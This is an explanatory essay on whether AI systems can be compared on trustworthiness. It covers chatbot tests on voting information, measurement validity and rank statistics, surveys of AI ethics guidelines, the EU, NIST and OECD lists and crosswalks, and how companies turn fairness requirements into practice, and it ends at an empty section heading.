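# Comparing AI Systems on Trustworthiness When Guidelines and Company Practices Differ

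## What trustworthiness means and what a fair comparison requires

Trustworthiness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which an AI system deserves to be relied on. The word spread through AI policy after April 2019, when an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Companies, governments and research institutes have issued many similar documents. Developers test their systems for properties such as safety and fairness, and outside groups run their own tests. A hospital choosing an AI product, or a regulator deciding where to look first, would like to use these guidelines and test results to tell better systems from worse ones. A common argument is that they cannot, because guidelines, company practices, tests and published results differ too much, and that the field therefore needs a standard way of evaluating AI systems.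 Whether this argument works depends largely on what its terms mean.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system. Voters may trust a chatbot that gives the wrong election date or distrust one that gives the right date. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) points out that trust matters only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, and that a trustworthy system does not automatically win trust. According to RAi UK's white paper *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people may trust a system in one domain and not in another, depending on how well they understand its limits. A survey of how much the public trusts various chatbots is therefore no evidence about which chatbot deserves trust.

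Trustworthiness also covers more than consistent performance (what engineers call reliability) and more than obedience to the law. In June 2026 Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's chatbot, twice gave November 4 as the date of that year's US midterm elections, which fell on November 3. An answer like that probably breaks no law, and a chatbot that repeated the wrong date every time would be consistent. It is harder to say what else the word covers. When the European experts circulated a draft of their guidelines, Loi (2019), in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, asked what "trustworthy" added to "reliable" or "ethical". Reinhardt later read roughly 100 guidelines and found no single principle that all of them tied to trustworthiness. Some included transparency or robustness, others economic growth. Reinhardt worries that the word will come to mean everything good, and that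 nobody will then be able to turn it into a test.

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 AI vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines trustworthiness more tightly, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A promise alone is therefore not enough, but the definition doesn't specify what the expectations are. If a chatbot answers questions about registering to vote, the voter expects the correct deadline. An election official may care more that the chatbot sends people to the official website, and a privacy regulator may care more that the company keeps no record of who asked. The chatbot can meet one of these expectations and fail the others, so two assessors could both apply the definition correctly and reach opposite verdicts. Expectations can also conflict. Reinhardt gives the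 example of transparency and privacy, which nobody can have in full for the same thing at the same time.

### Guidelines, standards and other kinds of document

People often use the names of the documents and checks in this field loosely. The differences matter because only some of these documents and checks produce anything a buyer could compare.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A document that lists values or properties AI should respect, usually without a way to test for them | The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* |
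| Framework | A scheme that divides the work of managing AI risks into steps | The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency |
| Standard | A specification from a recognised body, against which someone can check conformity | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI |
| Law | Binding rules with penalties | The European Union's AI Act |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items together with a rule for scoring the answers | JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests for language models |
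| Audit | An examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria | The bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools |
| Certificate | A statement from a certifying body that a product or organisation meets a standard | A certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 |

A developer can endorse a guideline and hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if no one has compared its model's answers with a rival's. Benchmarks produce scores, but each score applies to the particular thing tested, and assessors do not always test the same thing.

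### Model, product and organisation

Loi asked whether the AI, the people behind it, or both are supposed to be trustworthy. In practice, assessors look at three things. The first is the model, the trained network that turns an input into an output. Programmers can use it through a developer interface, or API, with little added to it. The second is a product, such as the Claude.ai website, which combines the model with other parts such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation), content filters, web search and on-screen notices. The third is the organisation behind the product, including its policies and staff.

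Measures for a single purpose can belong to the model, the product and the organisation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes changing the model through training that rewards Claude for even-handed answers on politics. In the product, the Claude.ai system prompt repeats this instruction, and a banner directs people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. At the organisational level, a threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. An assessor who queries the model through the API will see the effect of the training but may miss the other measures. RAi UK concludes that assessors must evaluate the whole system, since its components often come from different organisations.

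Loi asked whether a system is still the same system after retraining, and whether people should then reconsider their trust in it. Companies routinely replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so an assessment of "ChatGPT" is of little use without a date and model version.

### The 2026 voting-information test

The difference between a model and a product became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, had commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put voters' questions to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. The testers copied the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that, for an October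 sample of questions about voting logistics, 13.9% of the answers contained a wrong or outdated fact and 5.9% might have misled someone, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic objected that the testers had not fully tested the product. It said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's November 2026 article "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters". The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web interface.

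The objection is sound in principle, and other testers have raised it against their own work. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put election questions to six models, five of them through APIs, and warned that an API may lack the consumer product's filters and election safeguards. But if Claude's results on the web really were comparable, missing safeguards cannot explain much of its error rate. The safeguards could still matter to voters, because the TurboVote banner puts a better source next to a wrong date even though it doesn't correct the date. The two interfaces might therefore mislead different numbers of voters even if they gave the same number of wrong answers, so which one to test depends on what the tester is trying to measure.

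### Four levels of measurement

Social scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are properties that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that properties such as safety and fairness are constructs too, and adapt a four-level scheme from political science. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, including which observable facts count towards it. The instrument is the set of questions, annotators and scoring rules that puts the definition into practice. The score is the result of applying the instrument.

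Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. A team first chooses the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then chooses which linguistic patterns count as demeaning, such as likening a group to animals, objects or a disease, and decides to measure the total number of occurrences. These choices define what is being measured. The next step, which researchers call operationalisation, is to build the instrument by deciding who will do the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know the experience, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. The team then draws a sample of the system's outputs and gets a number.

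Keeping the levels apart lets people see what they disagree about. Someone may object that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a dispute about the concept. An auditor may find a bug that drops one pattern from the sum, which is a fault in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to an instrument, which makes it hard to know what the score measures.

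The two voting tests show how this plays out.

| Level | Gardner | De la Fuente and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Good information for voters | Good information for voters |
| Systematized concept: what counts as a failure | A stated fact is outdated or inaccurate | The same, and also an unclear answer or one that omits something the voter needs |
| Instrument | Google autocomplete questions in their exact wording | 15 questions for each of ten states, which analysts coded against prepared answers |
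| Score for Claude | One answer in three fails | 36% of English answers fail |

The two tests count different failures, so the match between one in three and 36% is at least partly luck rather than confirmation. Across the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested, 29% of English answers failed, and more than half of those failures were incomplete or unclear answers, which Gardner's figure does not include.

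Scores can also look contradictory when they measure different things. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 election-related prompts and scored 96% for political even-handedness. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 64% of the same model's English answers on voting were accurate and complete. Anthropic's 600 prompts tested whether the model refuses requests for things like election misinformation and helps with legitimate ones, which a model can do almost perfectly while still getting registration deadlines wrong.

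### Reliability, validity and rank agreement

From here on, reliability means that a test gives the same verdict when repeated on new items of the same kind. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once, and they call the differences between models "indicative rather than exact" because a language model can answer the same question differently on another run. In their English results, Grok 4.3 scored 66% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%, a gap of about three answers out of 150. Chance in the selection of questions would typically move either score by about four percentage points, so the gap is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

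A test is valid if it measures the construct it claims to measure. A test that asked for the date of the election in fifty different wordings might be very reliable, but it would reveal almost nothing about a chatbot's grasp of voter-identification rules. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for validity, two of which matter especially for comparing systems. Convergent validity means that a test's results agree with those of validated tests of the same or a similar construct. Discriminant validity means that the results don't closely match those of tests of something else. For example, a measure of demeaning text should not turn out to be a measure of merely hostile text. Validity also depends on how the score is used. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly for recent changes in election procedures and a history of controversy, so their figures are a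 reasonable guide to performance where the rules are changing but a poor guide to performance across the whole country.

Rank agreement is how closely several tests match in the order they give the same models. Suppose one test ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Spearman's correlation uses the difference between each model's two ranks, here 0, 1 and 1. Their squares sum to 2, so for three models the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orders and −1 reversed ones. Kendall's tau compares pairs of models. Both tests rank A above B and C but disagree about the order of B and C, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and can handle more than two tests at once, is 0.75. The same small disagreement therefore looks mild or serious depending on the statistic. With only three models, a randomly shuffled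 order would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.5 or higher half the time.

A real case looks much like the toy one. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the share of answers on news topics with at least one inaccuracy was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. De la Fuente and colleagues found the same order except with Claude and Grok swapped, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8 between the two rankings. Chance alone would produce agreement at least that close one time in six. Still, ChatGPT made fewer errors than Claude in both of these tests and in Gardner's, even though the testers asked different questions and defined an error differently, so that finding looks fairly solid. The order of Claude and Grok remains uncertain.

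### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires testers to measure the same quality in the same kind of system, use the same test with the same settings, and publish the results. These conditions are hard to meet even within a single study. Meta offered no API comparable to the others, so de la Fuente and colleagues typed their questions into its consumer chatbot by hand, and they do not treat Meta's results as directly comparable with the rest. Systems can also change during a study. Gardner reports that the AI services cited social media more often than campaign websites over the whole period, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media.

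Settings include the language of the question, the user's location, and whether the model may search the web. De la Fuente and colleagues found that switching the language alone from English to Spanish lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 7 percentage points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by more than 20, so two models that looked close in English were far apart in Spanish. The instrument includes the scorer, which turns answers into scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that changing the scorer can alter a model's safety score substantially. As for publication, de la Fuente and colleagues printed their full sets of questions and offer the data to researchers on request, whereas Gardner's October announcement left the full methodology to a final report due after the election. Without such details, outsiders cannot check whether the other conditions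 hold.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for a standard evaluation practice runs as follows.

1. Guidelines differ in the properties they list.
2. Companies apply the guidelines in different ways.
3. Tests with the same name disagree about which systems do better.
4. Developers publish results that do not overlap.
5. So nobody can compare AI systems on trustworthiness.
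6. So the field needs a standard evaluation practice.

Differences between guidelines would do little to hinder comparison if everyone ran the same valid tests and published the results, so the argument that nobody can compare systems depends mostly on its claims about tests and disclosure. Its conclusion is also too strong, because ChatGPT consistently came out ahead of Claude in the voting tests. Those tests better support the narrower claim that buyers cannot distinguish between systems with similar scores or apply a verdict about one property to another.

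The argument that a standard is needed because nobody can compare AI systems assumes that a standard would remove whatever prevents comparison. If tests disagree because their instruments are poor, a better shared instrument should help. If testers want different things from AI, as the ISO/IEC definition allows, a shared instrument would produce comparable scores on whichever property its designers preferred. Wallach and colleagues want to standardise the process of measurement, so that every tester states the concept, the instrument and the checks on validity, and readers can see when two scores are comparable. That is a much smaller demand than a single test for everyone, and people who call for "standard evaluation" do not always make clear which they mean.

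## How guidelines differ in what they ask for

Most guidelines list the same few principles. They differ far more in what each principle requires of an AI system. Since 2019, several research teams have collected guidelines and counted the principles in them. Their results only partly support the claim that guidelines list different properties, which is the first step in the argument for a standard evaluation practice.

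### The survey of 84 documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, produced the survey that later ones build on. No database of AI guidelines existed, so they assembled their own collection. They took 27 documents from four web pages that listed AI guidelines, then found 28 more through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", 17 in the reference lists of documents they had already found, and 12 among new publications up to 23 April 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, take an ethical position on what people should do, and be available in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

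Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, government agencies 18, research institutions 9, and international bodies 8. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but none came from an African or South American country. Twenty-four addressed the issuer's own members or employees, so a good share of these guidelines are internal rules rather than global ones.

One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 labels, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted the labels into eleven groups.

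| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the labels in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |
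| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues call an emerging convergence. They also found that the documents differ on how to interpret a principle, why it matters, which issues and people it covers, and how to put it into practice. For example, some documents assign responsibility to developers, others to designers, "institutions" or the whole industry, and they differ on whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is.

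Some of the agreement comes from how the labels were grouped. A document that promised software usable by blind people and one that promised compensation for wrongly rejected applicants would both count towards justice and fairness, even if neither mentioned what the other promised. Grouping is a reasonable way to summarise 1,180 labels, but the resulting figure of 68 overstates how many documents ask for the same thing.

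### What transparency requires

Transparency appears in more of the guidelines than any other principle, and it also shows their disagreement most clearly. Many of the documents call on developers to disclose more information, but they don't agree on what should be disclosed.

| What developers should disclose | A document that Jobin and colleagues cite for it |
|---|---|
| That they are using AI | The Toronto Declaration, from Access Now and Amnesty International |
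| Source code | The European Greens' position on robotics and AI |
| How the system uses data | SAP's guiding principles |
| The system's limitations | SAP's guiding principles; the EU expert group's guidelines |
| The evidence for using AI | The Royal College of Physicians' paper on AI in health |
| Who is responsible for the system | The Public Voice's Universal Guidelines |
| Investments in AI | DeepMind's ethics principles |
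| Possible impact | Sony's AI ethics guidelines |

Suppose company A describes how its chatbot uses data and where it tends to fail, but keeps the code secret. Company B publishes all its code and nothing else. A's chatbot is more transparent if judged on the disclosures in SAP's principles, but B's is more transparent if judged on source code, as in the Greens' paper. A buyer who asked only which chatbot was "more transparent" could get either answer, depending on which of these respectable guidelines was used.

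Guidelines also give different reasons for transparency. Most present it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, while some cite legal reasons or the need to build trust. The reason affects how much disclosure is enough, since a short, reassuring notice might win over users but contain nothing a court or an accident investigator could use. Guidelines differ in scope as well. Some apply the principle to data, some to automated decisions, and some to conversations between people and machines, where a chatbot might comply just by disclosing that it is a chatbot. The proposed methods partly reflect the issuers' interests. Jobin and colleagues found that audits were proposed mainly by data protection offices and non-profits, and technical solutions mostly by the private sector.

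Two documents can both require explanations but differ in how much they want explained. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) compares the wording of two such documents. *ARCC: An Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence* calls for explaining AI decisions "when appropriate" and for telling users about a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. *A Practical Guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence* calls for exposing the reasoning behind each decision and for letting people explore the training data. For example, a bank might tell every loan applicant what its scoring system does and how it can go wrong, and explain every rejection, but leave approvals unexplained and keep its training data private. It would arguably satisfy *ARCC*, but it would fail the *Practical Guide*.

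### Later and larger surveys

Later surveys broadly confirm that a few names recur, but they differ on how many principles there are and which is the most common. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major guidelines (22 in the later journal version). Except in very short documents, it counted an issue only if the guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph. Privacy, accountability and fairness tied for first place with 17 guidelines each, ahead of transparency with 15. Privacy appeared in 81% of these guidelines, compared with 56% of documents in the earlier survey, where it ranked fifth. The stricter counting rule, the choice of prominent documents, or both may explain the difference.

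The guidelines in that comparison also vary widely in depth. Microsoft's principles were 75 words long, while the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE, had more than 108,000 words. OpenAI's charter covered four of the 22 issues on Hagendorff's list, and the IEEE document covered 18. Only two guidelines explained in technical terms how to do what they recommended. Hagendorff also noticed that the most common issues were those for which engineers had developed, or could develop, technical fixes. If that is right, the convergence partly reflects what is easy to build and measure, and the issues mentioned least often are not necessarily less important to the people AI affects.

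Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, reviewed 27 academic studies instead of the guidelines themselves. They report 22 principles, although their table lists 21. The most common were transparency (17 studies), privacy (16), accountability (15) and fairness (14). Two of the 27 studies are the surveys by Jobin and colleagues and Hagendorff, so the similar result does not independently confirm those surveys. The review is more useful for its list of 15 obstacles to putting AI ethics into practice. Five studies pointed to a lack of ethical knowledge, three to vague principles, and two to organisations interpreting the same principles differently. These numbers are too small to rank the obstacles, but they show that researchers studying practice had encountered the vagueness that the surveys found in the guidelines.

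Corrêa and colleagues conducted a much larger survey, of 200 documents from 37 countries, and sorted the principles they found into 17 groups. The familiar principles were again among the most common, along with a broad group covering reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which appeared in 78% of documents. Governments mentioned transparency most often (89.5% of their documents), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil society organisations fairness (88.2%). Only 2% of all the documents offered practical tools, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or an algorithm for reducing bias.

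Corrêa and colleagues also published the definitions they found, some of which differ widely. The Internet Society, for instance, connects fairness with AI that provides social and economic opportunities for everyone, while New Zealand's *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa* defines fairness as AI systems not doing unjust harm. A translation app that works only in English and French might meet the New Zealand definition and still do little for fairness in the Internet Society's sense.

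Some survey methods cannot detect such differences. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, searched principles from 29 countries for 33 keywords and found transparency cited most. They counted any word containing, for example, "fair" or "transparen", which is consistent but shows only that a word is present. The coding form in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) is better suited to detecting these differences because it records separately whether a document mentions a principle, defines it clearly, and provides concrete ways of implementing it.

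The number of principles depends largely on how finely researchers sort them. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) derives four, each with three sub-principles, from a mixture of AI guidelines and developers' documentation. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) used finer categories. They hand-coded six prominent documents from international bodies, including the EU's 2019 guidelines, the EU's AI Act and the OECD's recommendation, and identified 75 concepts, of which only 18, about a quarter, occurred in all six. The same study found accountability less prominent in later EU documents than in the 2019 guidelines, with compliance and enforcement taking its place. A developer's claim to follow "the EU approach" could therefore mean rather different things in 2019 and 2025.

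### The EU, NIST and OECD lists

Three lists have been especially influential. The EU's expert group set out seven requirements in its 2019 guidelines and later turned them into a self-assessment list called ALTAI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. In January 2023, NIST published seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework.

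| Property | EU requirement | NIST characteristic | OECD principle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Part of technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Part of robustness, security and safety | Broad match; separate only in NIST's list |
| Safety and security | Technical robustness and safety | Safe; secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety | Broad match |
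| Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency and explainability | Same name, different scope |
| Explainability | Part of transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability | Separate only in NIST's list |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Same name, different emphasis |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Part of respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Same name; the EU adds data quality and access |
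| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Part of respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Same name, different meaning |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | None | Part of respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Missing from NIST's list |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | None | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Missing from NIST's list; growth only in the OECD's |

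The lists agree most on properties that engineers already tested for in other kinds of software, such as reliability and security, and less on transparency. The EU requirement covers keeping records of how a system reached its results, explaining those results, and telling people that they are dealing with AI. In *Crosswalk 1*, a comparison with Japan's AI guidelines, NIST defines transparency as how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people using it. NIST treats explaining the mechanism behind an output as a separate characteristic. A chatbot with thorough public documentation but no means of explaining its answers could therefore do well on transparency under NIST's list and only moderately under the EU's.

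The EU group counts consulting the people a system may affect as part of fairness, while NIST focuses on bias and discrimination and warns that perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and applications. Neither chooses among competing fairness metrics.

A framework can cover topics that its headline list leaves out. Human oversight and environmental impact are not among NIST's seven characteristics, but other parts of the framework cover both as tasks for the organisation. Someone who compared only the headline lists would wrongly conclude that NIST had ignored them.

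The lists also change with politics. NIST reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. The EU requirements include both diversity and the environment. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment, so assessments against the NIST framework will soon need to specify which version they used.

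### What crosswalks do

Standards bodies have tried to connect the lists through crosswalks, which are tables that match the parts of one framework to the parts of another. A company that has organised its risk management around NIST's framework can use a crosswalk to look up which parts of Japan's or Singapore's guidelines it has probably covered already. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists more than a dozen, from contributors including Korea, Singapore and Microsoft. Microsoft's is for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. NIST cautions on the same page that a listing doesn't mean that either document fully covers the other.

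NIST's *Crosswalk* of January 2023, which compares the seven characteristics with four other documents, shows how loose a match can be. One of those documents is Executive Order 13960, on the US government's own use of AI. NIST matches both privacy and fairness to a single phrase in the order, "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values". The match is defensible because US law protects both, but an agency that had shown its system to be lawful would have no privacy or fairness results to compare with anyone else's.

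The two parts of the comparison with Japan give rather different impressions. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* covers 39 topics and lists "No differences noted" for 33 of them, including privacy, explainability, and security and resilience. Yet NIST's *Crosswalk 1* reports that the Japanese guidelines don't define privacy or explainability and don't clearly mention resilience. A footnote resolves most of the conflict by explaining that "No differences noted" means the reviewers identified no major conceptual difference, and that other differences may still exist. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily take the table as proof that the two frameworks set equivalent requirements.

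Two guidelines can both ask for accuracy but call for different tests. NIST's framework defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values. Under the Japanese guidelines, an AI system is accurate if it works satisfactorily for the requirements. Suppose a system that reads X-rays gives the right diagnosis in 86% of cases. A tester using NIST's definition would report 86%, or perhaps separate figures for missed diseases and false alarms. Under the Japanese definition, the system is accurate if the hospital required 80% and inaccurate if it required 90%. Both testers could say they assessed accuracy, and a crosswalk would put their results in the same row.

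In the four-level scheme of Wallach and colleagues, crosswalks connect background concepts and sometimes explicit definitions, but do not specify the instrument, meaning the test itself. Some frameworks do include standardised tests, such as Singapore's AI Verify, which covers 11 principles. Singapore matched it to NIST's generative AI profile in a crosswalk that NIST (2025) published. But NIST's profile consists of suggested actions, so the crosswalk links AI Verify's tests and processes to actions, and a company does not get a test score by taking those actions.

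Officials have long known that shared terms need shared definitions. In a joint roadmap (NIST, 2022), the EU and US planned common definitions of "trustworthy", "risk", "bias", "robustness" and other terms as groundwork for standards. Four years later, Golpayegani and colleagues still describe a pattern of "same terminology, different values" among international bodies and recommend shared vocabularies.

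### Is agreement on five principles enough?

One could object that this focus on definitions misses the main result, which is that the documents largely agree on principles. The survey of 84 documents covered governments, companies and campaign groups with very different interests, and more than half of the documents named each of the same five principles. Fjeld and colleagues' survey of 36 documents, which Corrêa and colleagues summarise, found fairness in every document and privacy in 97%. Broad principles are also normal in ethics and law. For example, constitutions guarantee free speech without defining it for every case, and courts fill in the details later.

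The objection is right that the agreement has practical value. Testers can use it to decide which subjects to cover, and a developer that publishes nothing about privacy can't easily argue that nobody expected it to. But the agreement is weaker than the phrase "convergence on five principles" suggests. Only 47 of the 84 documents mention privacy, so at most 47 can contain all five principles, and the counts don't rule out that none do. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) also proposes a different list of five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability combines understanding how a system works with knowing who is responsible for it, and privacy is treated as part of avoiding harm. Much of the difference between the lists is in how they group principles, but a scorecard with one grade per principle would look different under each.

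Besides agreed names for principles, a comparison needs a way to test each principle and a way to handle conflicts between them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the 84 documents did not converge on how to put any of the principles into practice. As an example of a conflict, Jobin and colleagues note that collecting larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. If one hiring tool records applicants' ethnicity so that its maker can check for discrimination, and another does not, a guideline that endorses both fairness and privacy does not show an employer which tool is better. Constitutions rely on courts to settle such cases, and voluntary guidelines have no courts, so the comparison with constitutions supports this reply.

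Differences between guidelines cause the most harm when a company cites a guideline as evidence that its system is trustworthy. If two developers say they follow the OECD principles, a buyer still has to find out what each did to follow them.

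## How companies turn guidelines into practice

A company that endorses a guideline still has to decide what its staff will do. If the guideline requires a system to be fair, someone has to interpret that requirement for a particular product, choose a tool to check whether the product meets it, set a threshold and approve the release. Two careful companies can make different choices at any of these steps, even if they made the same choices at every earlier step.

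### Following one requirement to release

Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applications, and both have endorsed the OECD principles. How each interprets "fair" will depend partly on which department is in charge of AI governance. A compliance team will probably start from discrimination law, while data analysts are more likely to look for a gap they can calculate, such as the difference between the shares of men and women whom the software recommends for interview. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, includes a survey of business leaders conducted with the consultancy McKinsey. In 2025, information security had primary responsibility for AI governance at 21% of organisations, risk and compliance at 19%, dedicated AI governance staff at 17%, and data and analytics at 13%, while 5% had no department with primary responsibility.

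Responsibility is often less clear than these figures suggest. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whose employers ranged from under 50 staff to more than 100,000. Ten of the 15 wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to trust without proof that other companies complied. In the hiring example, the supplier might expect each employer to test the software on its own applicants, while the employer assumes the supplier has already tested it.

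Even if both companies define fairness as similar recommendation rates for men and women, they may choose different tools. One might fill out a questionnaire about its data and procedures and learn that its training data came mostly from years in which its clients hired few women. The other might run past applications through Fairlearn, Microsoft's software for measuring bias, and find a gap in recommendation rates that nobody had suspected. Twelve of the interviewees raised the risk of embedded bias, but six reported a lack of systematic bias testing and eight reported a lack of assessment tools.

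The companies can set different thresholds even when they use the same tool. Suppose the software recommends 30% of men and 23% of women. If one company allows a gap of 5 percentage points and the other allows 10, this result fails at the first and passes at the second. The OECD principles do not specify an acceptable gap. Six interviewees described fairness as a matter of degree, which is reasonable, but someone still has to choose a threshold.

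The companies may also differ on who can release software that fails. One might hold it back until the gap closes, while the other might let a product manager launch it with a plan to fix it later. Commercial pressure can affect this decision. Six interviewees saw a conflict between fairness and profitability, 13 described a rush to adopt AI without proper attention to risk, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off on compliance.

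These counts show how many people raised a point, not how common the problem is in industry. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and interviewed no machine-learning engineers, who might have known about tests that colleagues in marketing or customer support had never seen. They also didn't ask two companies to assess the same system, so although the interviews are good evidence that companies have room to reach different verdicts, they don't show how much those verdicts differ.

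### Questionnaires and automated tools

Many companies assess themselves. One prominent questionnaire is the EU's 2020 Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which has checklists for the seven requirements. Its fairness questions include whether the developer has procedures for avoiding unfair bias, whether it considered definitions of fairness other than the one it chose, and whether it measured fairness by its chosen definition. ALTAI does not prescribe a definition or a passing result, so both companies in the hiring example could truthfully answer yes to all three questions.

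Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, object that self-assessment of this kind is subjective. They argue that guidelines cover all of trustworthiness but don't quantify it, while technical tools quantify only parts of it. They propose representing the requirements and their components as a network and scoring it with PageRank and TrustRank, two algorithms developed for ranking web pages. That could make the scoring more consistent, though people would still have to decide what goes into the network.

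*Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) classifies the available methods by how much of the work people do. Its main findings are based on 34 of the 392 papers screened. Conceptual proposals, which lacked either testing or practical detail, were the most common of the four groups.

| Method | What people do | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Answer questions and judge the evidence | ALTAI | Slow, and the answers depend on the assessor |
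| Semi-automated | Set thresholds or choose between conflicting metrics, then let software calculate | FairHIL, which lets users adjust the weight of each feature and retrain the model | Results depend on what people choose |
| Automated | Choose the tool and supply the data | Fairlearn; IBM's AI Fairness 360 | Works only for properties that have a metric |

Fairness has the largest number of automated methods because researchers have developed many metrics for it. But calling these methods automated can be misleading. McCormack and Bendechache describe Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 as working without human intervention, yet they also cite researchers who judged the tools impractical because using them to reduce age bias in job selection took so much human effort. Practitioners also struggled to translate real concerns about fairness into something the tools could measure, and most of the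 judgement comes before anyone runs the software.

The review also found that evaluation criteria and metrics were inconsistent even between similar industries using similar methods. Differences between industries, such as banking and medicine, or between tools, such as questionnaires and software, therefore don't fully explain the inconsistency. This finding is probably the most direct support for the claim that practice varies too much for comparison, although it concerns methods in published papers, not a sample of companies at work.

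Some variation is still justified. Clinicians in one of the reviewed studies thought context was essential to judging whether a medical AI system was fair, and preferred to keep a person involved. McCormack and Bendechache therefore recommend benchmarks and acceptable thresholds for each use case. Evaluators would then give two hiring tools the same test, but wouldn't have to compare a hiring tool with a system that reads X-rays.

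### Internal tests and public benchmarks

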